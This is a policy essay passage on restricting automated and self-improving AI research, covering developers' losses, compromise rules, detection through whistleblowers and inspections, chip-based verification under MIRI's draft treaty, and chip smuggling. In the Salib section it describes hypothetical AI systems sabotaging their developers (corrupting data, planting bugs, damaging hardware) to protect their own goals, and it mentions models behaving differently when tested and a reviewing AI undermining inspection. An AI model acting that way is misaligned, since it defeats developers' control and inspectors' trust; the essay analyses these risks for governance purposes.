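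The loss to developers is also likely to grow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data that reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Six months of data from one company's prototype index cannot support a date that precise. Still, if AI came to multiply research labor by ten, the square-root loss would rise from 42 to 68 percent. The outcomes of automated research considered in Hyperdimensional range from a new model every month or two to superintelligence within a couple of years. Near the upper end, developers would give up an enormous gain in capability, which is what supporters of a ban want to prevent. An agreement would be easier to reach before laboratories depend on that gain.

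### Giving up only part of it

One compromise would require a person to approve every change that AI makes. AI could still do most of the work of writing and testing code, but people would have to review changes as fast as AI made them. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that the company analyzed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Approving a billion decisions in a month, at ten seconds each, would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Automated monitors now check the agents, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

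Most of those decisions are presumably trivial, so a sensible rule would cover only finished changes to the code. Even then, an engineer who used to spend a tenth of the week reviewing code would need four-fifths of it to review eight times as much, and Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every proposed change before it is added to the code. A tired reviewer could easily start approving whatever Claude has passed, and the laboratory would then be close to full automation even though a person still approved each change.

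Another compromise would let AI write code but leave the design of models to people. Developers would lose little good judgment by doing this today. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In a repeat of the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

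The laboratory would lose more in automated experimentation. A ban on AI-designed experiments would forbid work like an April 2026 project in which Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

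Coding can also easily become design. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The task looks like coding, but it produces a faster way to train a model. An engineer who asks for twenty versions of a training program and keeps the best has implicitly handed over part of the design. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, an exception for coding would preserve much of the acceleration that a ban is supposed to stop.

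The third option is to allow only narrow systems in AI research, such as programs that tune a training run's settings. Laboratories would have to stop using Claude and other general models in their research, so they would lose nearly all of the gain that METR measured. If the rule also limited products to narrow systems, they would have to stop selling general assistants. Yet a laboratory could still fully automate its research by building one narrow tool to propose designs, another to write the code and a third to judge the results, then connecting them in a loop.

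None of the three options is effective while requiring developers to give up little. Approval of finished changes comes closest, because it keeps most of AI's help and leaves a record for inspectors to examine, but it needs a limit on how much each reviewer may approve.

### Whether AI systems would refuse to improve themselves

There is an argument that the most dangerous kind of self-improvement may not need a ban at all. The usual fear is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would improve itself, because greater ability makes any goal easier to reach. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that such a system would face the same problem as its makers. It could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals, and a successor with other goals might destroy it. (Salib speaks of AI systems' wants and fears, but his argument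 requires only that they act as if they had them.)

Salib argues that a system would struggle to give its successor the same goal, because training often produces a goal that only resembles the intended one. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to open chests with keys. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce, so the system learned to collect every key. It kept doing so when the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, even though half of the keys were then useless. A system's real goals are spread across its weights in a form that nobody can yet read, so it could not simply copy them into a successor. Even an exact copy might not help, because a system whose goal is to make paper clips *itself* would compete with its own copy.

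The outcome then depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: seeing this danger, building a better system, and making that system share their goals. Salib thinks they will probably gain them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Ordinary people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI share their goals. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way," until AIs solve that last problem.

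Nothing like this has happened yet. Anthropic's models became much better at AI research in 2026, and the company's progress sped up as it used them more. That does not refute Salib, since these models may fall short of the general human level he had in mind. But his argument concerns systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, and today people make that decision. He concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, or do so with narrow tools that have no view of their own goals, and he calls this "a serious danger."

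Even a system that fits his description might cooperate. If its developers are going to replace it anyway, it may do better to help, because refusing would leave it with no influence over its successor's goals. A refusal might also be unsafe. Salib suggests that AI systems might stop people from building better ones by corrupting data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. A government could hardly rely on such sabotage for enforcement, because a system that sabotages its developers to protect its own goals is already out of their control.

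## How forbidden research could be detected

Secret AI research can be exposed through the things it needs: skilled people, chips to run experiments on, and some record of the results. An employee may talk, a large purchase of chips leaves a trail of payments, and a search may turn up code and notes. Skeptics often overlook this because they picture AI research as code on an ordinary computer, which no inspector could hope to find. Larger projects are more likely to be exposed, so how well detection works depends largely on how small a project can be and still produce something important.

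### How many people and chips the research needs

Few people have the skills to advance the best AI systems. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts the contributors whom six developers listed for their models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 down to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. The six lists add up to 2,708 people. Allowing for companies that publish no list, the draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Wider definitions include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions who have some basic technical knowledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. Aaron Scher works at MIRI and helped draft the treaty.

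Governments could plausibly keep track of where 5,000 experts work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends checking that such experts are not working on secret national projects, and the draft treaty would have inspectors monitor their employment. If forty well-known researchers left their jobs in the same year and stopped publishing, other governments would want to know why. A list of them would go out of date, though, because many of the methods are public and universities keep training new people.

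Small experiments are much harder to find than missing experts. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 methods that went into two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into their predecessors. For each method, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and worked out the speed of the hardware. About half of the methods would have been possible on eight H100 chips or fewer.

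The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was among the advances that took the least computation. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could repeat them all in about 28 hours.

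Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world, though he did not study the question in detail. The draft treaty does not require anyone to declare a cluster that small, and it lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the inventors and their successors used more compute than he counted. But they had little reason to save compute, and people with only eight chips would waste less. Among methods that took a significant amount of compute, the total used also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the hardware used to develop new methods grew by a factor of about 2.1. The price-performance of chips improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips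 explain just part of this growth. If the trends continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which would be far easier to notice than eight.

Researchers also need to know whether a method that works on a small model will work on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend holds up to the scale of 2023 models, LSTMs would need 352 times as much.

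By one estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text account for a factor of about 1,300. Both help large models far more than small ones. The other changes included in the estimate contributed a factor of only 2.6.

Scher finds this result somewhat hopeful, because anyone who wants to confirm a method at scale needs more chips and is easier to detect. That is reasonable, but the evidence does not show that important methods can be recognized *only* at scale. The transformer was clearly better even in the small experiments, though a small laboratory could not have seen how much better it would become. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so the figure for 2023 is extrapolated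 far beyond their experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. People confined to eight chips would look for methods that work at that scale. For now, a small hidden group can probably make real discoveries, but it would struggle to turn them into a powerful system without a large cluster.

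### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A secret state project, such as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, would have excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centers, and inspectors might not know it existed. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is highly skilled but generally obeys the law. Rogue researchers, perhaps academics with an ideological motive, have few resources and would make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

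His catalog contains 28 mechanisms. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five at monitored chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as having heads of government declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. The seven below are among the most important. How well each would work against each violator is a matter of judgment, since no such agreement exists to test them on.

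| Mechanism | Secret state project | Known company | Rogue researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | Good, if staff can safely reach an outsider | Good | Weak, because few people know |
| Intelligence gathering | The main tool | Good | Weak, unless they publish or recruit |
| Interviews | Weak, because the state can prepare its staff | Good | Fair, if inspectors know their names |
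| International search warrants | Good, but only after a tip | Good | Good, but only after a tip |
| Resident auditors | None | Good | None |
| AI-assisted code review | None | Good | None |
| Review of training runs | Only if the project uses monitored chips | Good | Only if they use monitored chips |

Known companies would be the easiest to police, and they employ most of the people who can do this research. Unidentified violators would be harder to police, and inspectors would depend mainly on informants and spies to find them.

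### Informants, spies and searches

A large project is hard to keep secret because any member can expose it. If 200 people work on a project and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Real employees do not decide independently, since the leaders of a secret project choose people they trust and keep many of them ignorant of its purpose. Even so, a small increase in each person's willingness to talk can greatly raise the chance of exposure.

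Paying informants is one way to encourage people to report forbidden research. Scher's model is the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The program also offers anonymity and protection against retaliation. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the SEC's awards have recently risen again and that lawyers see a surge of tips because of AI.

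The SEC's method would suit an AI company that a government can fine, but not a secret state project, because nobody is likely to collect a fine from the state that runs it. A new US Justice Department program for reporting fraud pays sooner, before the case ends. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division's Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026), an informant can receive $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges. An AI agreement could pay from a common fund as soon as inspectors confirmed a tip. But the payments would have to be much larger, because $30,000 is very little for someone who risks prison or has to leave the country.

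For people in that position, safety probably matters more than money. The draft treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and travel documents, and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. It leaves out cash rewards, which some governments might see as paying their citizens to betray them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the more basic problem that a government might block or alter an informant's messages. It suggests, among other things, that every employee have a private meeting of equal length with the inspectors, so that the schedule does not reveal who reported something.

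The United States already has some of the necessary whistleblower law. California protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report serious risks, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous way to report (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for workers at AI companies (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*). A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been pending since May 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

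These measures cover safety risks and breaches of existing law. Research on self-modifying AI is legal, so an employee who reported it would probably need to show that it created a danger or broke some other rule. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Employees could then report a company that broke this requirement.

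Intelligence agencies can look for a project that nobody has reported. If they already suspect a group, they can intercept its communications, follow its payments for chips and staff, and talk to people close to it. If they have no suspect, Scher proposes starting with people and organizations that have the means and motive to break the rules. The precedent is the search for secret weapons programs, but he thinks AI research would be harder to find, since only its chips and data centers have much of a physical presence and a small project needs few of them.

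*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a large data center, with the power of 100,000 H100s, would be difficult to hide, but that agencies could not completely rule out a hidden one. It recommends whistleblower programs to complement the agencies' work.

Intelligence agencies can also warn of weapons that don't exist. Scher cites a 2004 British review for past methods of finding secret weapons. The government ordered it after the invasion of Iraq, when the weapons that intelligence agencies had warned about were not found. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to check an accusation before anyone acted on it.

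Interviews and searches could help detect forbidden research. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and the draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials question people who used to do restricted research. A researcher's own government could send an observer to protect the researcher from misconduct by foreign interrogators, but a researcher whose government runs the secret project is unlikely to admit it in front of that observer.

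Scher also suggests research into better lie detection. US intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Screening a large group for a rare offense is difficult even with a fairly good test. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 researchers, ten of whom are violators, with a test that catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. The test would flag eight violators and about 500 innocent researchers. The results might help inspectors decide whom to investigate further, but they could not justify punishing anyone.

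A search of offices and computers can produce stronger evidence, because research is difficult enough that people write down their ideas and results. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve such searches, to prevent governments from protecting their own violators or harassing foreign companies. His precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded one, so there is little evidence of how these inspections would work between rivals.

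The draft treaty includes a weaker version of the idea. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed by consensus. The council would at first include only the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Approval by a judge would avoid this problem. The treaty also limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year, which may be enough to follow up good tips but is far too few for a general search for small clusters.

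### Auditors, code review and training runs

A company that has declared itself to inspectors can be held to much stricter rules. Scher would place full-time auditors inside the organizations most likely to do restricted research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in an AI company could attend meetings, get to know the staff, and notice when a team's work did not match its stated purpose. But a research laboratory's work changes far more from day to day than a nuclear plant's, so an auditor would need to understand the research well enough to recognize a forbidden experiment.

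Auditors could not read everything either, because AI agents now produce far more code than a few inspectors could follow. Scher therefore proposes that an AI system screen all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only whether it had found a likely violation, such as a new training algorithm, and inspectors would not see the rest. This would protect companies' trade secrets, as Joy had called for.

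Programmers already use AI to review code for bugs and security flaws. Using it to enforce a ban would be harder. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company submitted all its code every time. They would also need a reviewing system that understood advanced AI research, could not be tricked, and did not try to undermine the inspection. A government might hesitate to trust a system built by one of the companies under review.

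The rules could also require a company to keep records, register its research plans in advance, and have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has similarly required American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements would make it harder for managers to claim later that they had not known about a violation, though they would not stop a determined violator. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, and it would make it hard for anyone who did unregistered research to say they had misunderstood the rules.

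Reviewing the code for training runs could also catch violators who developed new methods elsewhere. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run large enough to need approval would submit all the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the whitelist, and both would have to approve the run in writing. If a hidden group discovered a better training method on eight chips and took it to a monitored data center to train a large model, the inspectors would see code that is not on the whitelist and ask where it came from.

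Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this check would matter, because the methods that gain the most from scale are the ones a violator would most want to run on a large cluster. Scher gives no precedent for the review itself, but the START I treaty is a loose one. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The review cannot catch a group with its own large hidden cluster, so its value depends on how many of the world's chips inspectors have found.

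Inspectors can also look for the effects of forbidden research. If chips and research were both restricted, AI systems should stop improving, so a new model that did much better than expected would suggest someone had broken the rules. This could work even if inspectors see little of how companies build their models, as long as they can test the models. Such a result would be a reason to investigate further but could not prove a violation, because nobody can accurately predict how capable a model should be, and some models now behave differently when being tested.

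### How much research would survive a ban

Inspectors would have less forbidden research to find if most people obeyed a ban. Scher expects a ban to cut the total effort put into advanced AI research to about 1 to 10 percent of its former level, because he thinks most researchers and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw their money, and the work would become stigmatized. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced, and offers no data for the range.

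If progress varies with the square root of effort, as in the earlier estimate of what laboratories would lose, cutting effort to a tenth would slow progress to about 32 percent of its former pace, and cutting it to a hundredth would slow it to 10 percent. Research would continue, but work that used to take ten years would take between about 32 and 100 years.

The remaining effort might also be unusually productive. The people most likely to continue are those with government backing, and they might include some of the few hundred researchers who matter most. One well-funded state project could be more dangerous than a much larger number of hobbyists, even if both made up the same share of the original effort.

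### When AI systems do the research

Most of these detection methods depend on people, and a secret project will need fewer of them as AI takes over the work. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but that compute alone will be enough once AI systems are good enough. In the earlier example, a project with 200 members had an 87 percent chance of being reported within a year. If AI let ten people do the same work, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and it would take 20 years to reach 87 percent. Interviews and employment records would also reveal less, because a project that never hired a well-known researcher would cause no unexplained absence.

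Automation also has some advantages for inspectors, who can monitor an AI system far more closely than they can monitor a person without raising the same legal and moral objections. In a declared company, they could have every instruction and every line of code recorded and reviewed. They could not do this in a secret project, and AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

Governments could try to keep AI systems that can do this research from being built, or at least from spreading. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring finished models to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. But no test can yet establish the most a model can do. Capable models may also already exist, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads. If so, governments would have to stop violators from obtaining their weights,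 and Scher doubts that any company's security would hold against a well-resourced state.

A secret project with a capable model would still have to test its ideas. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much a shortage of compute slows their research, and the published studies disagree. If AI systems produced ideas much faster than a small cluster could test them, the project would need more chips and become easier to find, but it could stay small if the systems could work out most answers without experiments. Either way, it would need chips to run the AI systems themselves, so inspectors would have to shift some of their time from looking for people to looking for hardware.

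## Control through chips and data centers

Most proposals for restricting advanced AI target hardware, because chips are much harder to make, copy and hide than ideas. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most of these chips need. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips use, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few sites could count most of the world's new AI chips, though they would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

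Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice when they are running. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before any cooling. A site that size gives off a lot of heat and needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

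Training also occupies the chips for a long time, about a month in the earlier example of 10,000 H100s. Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most similar to uranium for the purposes of inspection.

### The chip rules in the MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. No government can recall the downloaded copies, so the treaty tries only to prevent large modifications to these models.

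The rules on sites require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 16 H100 chips, to be in a facility that its government has declared to inspectors. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. The same requirement applies to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. Clusters of newer chips would often reach the memory limit first. Nvidia's H200, for example, computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of ten would have to be in a declared facility.

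MIRI chose 16 partly because so few chips would take years to complete a prohibited run. The calculation has four steps:

1. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in an 8-bit number format, which is less precise but faster than the usual 16-bit one.
2. Real training runs keep the chips only partly busy. At half of full speed, each chip does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
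3. Sixteen chips therefore do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
4. Dividing 10²² by 1.58 × 10¹⁶ gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years.

MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the figure used earlier for an H100, the same cluster would need 18 days and five years, respectively. Either way, someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could enter the monitored range within weeks.

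| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When MIRI expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule in the last column conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments only 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. The slower schedule is probably more realistic, but it would give a hidden cluster of 32 H100s enough time to finish a prohibited run, which takes about a year at MIRI's assumed speed.

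Large data centers could stay in place under the same owners once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Governments would submit a register of the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, because a thief could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

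Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member governments would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty, and any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Those two governments could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. The treaty also restricts research into better AI chips, partly because a more efficient chip makes a data center easier to hide.

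These controls depend heavily on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could hardly sign the treaty as a state. MIRI suggests a special arrangement like the one that already allows international nuclear inspectors into Taiwan.

### How inspectors would check what chips are doing

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists four things inspectors must establish: that the declared work took place as described, that it was allowed, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centers exist. A sensible violator would target the weakest of these four checks.

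A chip register would mainly help detect hidden data centers. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the register, which would cover each chip from manufacture until destruction, and confirm that each was where its owner said. They could do some of these checks remotely. A computer at a known location would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key stored in its hardware and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. But current chips would need new built-in software to do this, and according to the draft treaty, owners could decline to install it. A skilled government might also extract the key and have another machine answer in the chip's place.

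To let inspectors check declared work, the operator of a data center would keep the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Inspectors could then re-run randomly chosen segments of the training and see whether they got the same results. If a company falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 segments, inspectors who re-ran 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. A company that falsified only five would escape detection about three times in four. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company might invent records that pass this test without having done the declared training, so inspectors would need further tests for faked data and code.

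Companies and armies would resist handing over such records. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the rival states would build and guard together. During a run, its operator gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the run's records that does not reveal them. Later the operator feeds the full records into the neutral data center, which checks that they produce the same string and then tests them against the rules. Inspectors learn only the result of the test. The operator cannot rewrite the records after giving inspectors the string, because altered records would produce a different one.

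Inspectors could also look for physical differences between training and inference. In training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need much faster connections than for answering users. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could require slow cables between chips, so that a data center could run large models but not train them efficiently. Power use is another clue, though Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to complete any of their four checks, since it may distinguish training from inference but not permitted training from prohibited training. Telling training from inference is also less useful when developers train models on text that other models have generated, since generating it counts as inference.

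A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of each approved model's weights, and security features in each chip would record which weights it had loaded. The draft treaty would need some check of this kind because it would let data centers keep running older models. But a fingerprint does not show what a model is being used for. Models now do much of the research at companies such as Anthropic, so either the approved list would have to exclude the best current models or inspectors would have to monitor what people asked the models to do.

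### What is ready and what would take years

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement on its own, and using several would give inspectors a backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it does | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records and signs what it runs | Some chips have early versions, which are probably possible to hack |
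| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Usable with little preparation |
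| National intelligence | Agencies search for evidence on their own | Already in use |

The three layers that are ready rely largely on people. As AI took over the research, the technical layers would therefore matter more, but they still need development.

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computation, but that states could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace much of the world's stock. MIRI similarly expects that chip features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. It hopes engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew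 where those chips were.

Researchers disagree more about the security features that chips already have. Harack and colleagues see them as one possible basis for a rapid start. Baker and colleagues expect them to fail against a determined state, and the record supports that caution. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel also reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

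These timetables are expert judgments, and they are not fully independent because some people worked on more than one of the three documents. They also assume that the work will be funded. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, about the price of 137 H100s. The field has had little practical testing, although the UK AI Security Institute has used existing chip features in a pilot test of a model that kept each side's information private.

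In the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the draft treaty would monitor some that are much smaller. At MIRI's assumed speed, 2,000 H100s running for two months do about 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Smaller projects are easier to hide from physical sensors. If meters in a data center with 10,000 H100s had a 2 percent error, an operator could hide the work of 200 chips, enough to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

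The draft treaty sets a crude rule for the years before better monitoring methods exist. If inspectors cannot establish what a declared chip is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off, which they already know how to do. A restriction on declared chips can therefore be enforced even with poor monitoring technology. However, the owners lose the use of their hardware, and a government that considers this loss too great may refuse to sign.

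### What US export controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This is the largest attempt to keep these chips from a determined buyer, and many have still got through. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays Bloomberg reporting from October 2026, says US officials believe smugglers have taken at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. The figure matches the planned capacity of dozens of data centers in western China, so it may be more an inference from the buildings than a count of chips. In 2025, MIRI estimated the number at between 100,000 and a million H100s but gave no source.

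In the best-known case, prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and that the servers went straight to China. To deceive compliance staff, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the stickers on genuine Nvidia equipment and put them on dummy servers. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

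The case suggests that a treaty register based on labels would be nearly worthless, so inspectors must verify each chip's identity from the chip itself. They should also check electricity use, which is hard to fake. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its purchases required. Nvidia disagrees, saying that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country are not a warning sign. An inspector with access to power records could have settled the question by checking where the servers were plugged in.

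Other smugglers appear to have used ordinary false paperwork. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small Californian computer company, on charges of sending servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The alleged buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight H100s, that order alone would be more than 13 times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster.

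Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's newer B300 servers. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. Buyers can also be based in the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

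Prosecutions have increased, but they come late. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives an official count of 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, but the criminal investigation became public only in November 2026, with no charges announced. Lui's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest. According to the table above, even 100 smuggled H100s could complete a prohibited training run in four months.

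The US has both loosened and tightened its chip export policy. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China, after lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By December 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing to require licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, with an exception for some US-headquartered firms, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Legal sales would increase the number of chips that a later treaty had to bring under inspection, but they would leave sales records.

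This record is evidence that chips leak across borders when a rich buyer wants them. But the export controls are a poor model of a treaty in one important respect, because they target China, which has no reason to help enforce them, and American inspectors cannot count the chips once they arrive there. Under MIRI's proposal, China would help enforce the treaty and open its own data centers to inspection. The record is better evidence of what would happen if China refused to join, or joined and cheated.

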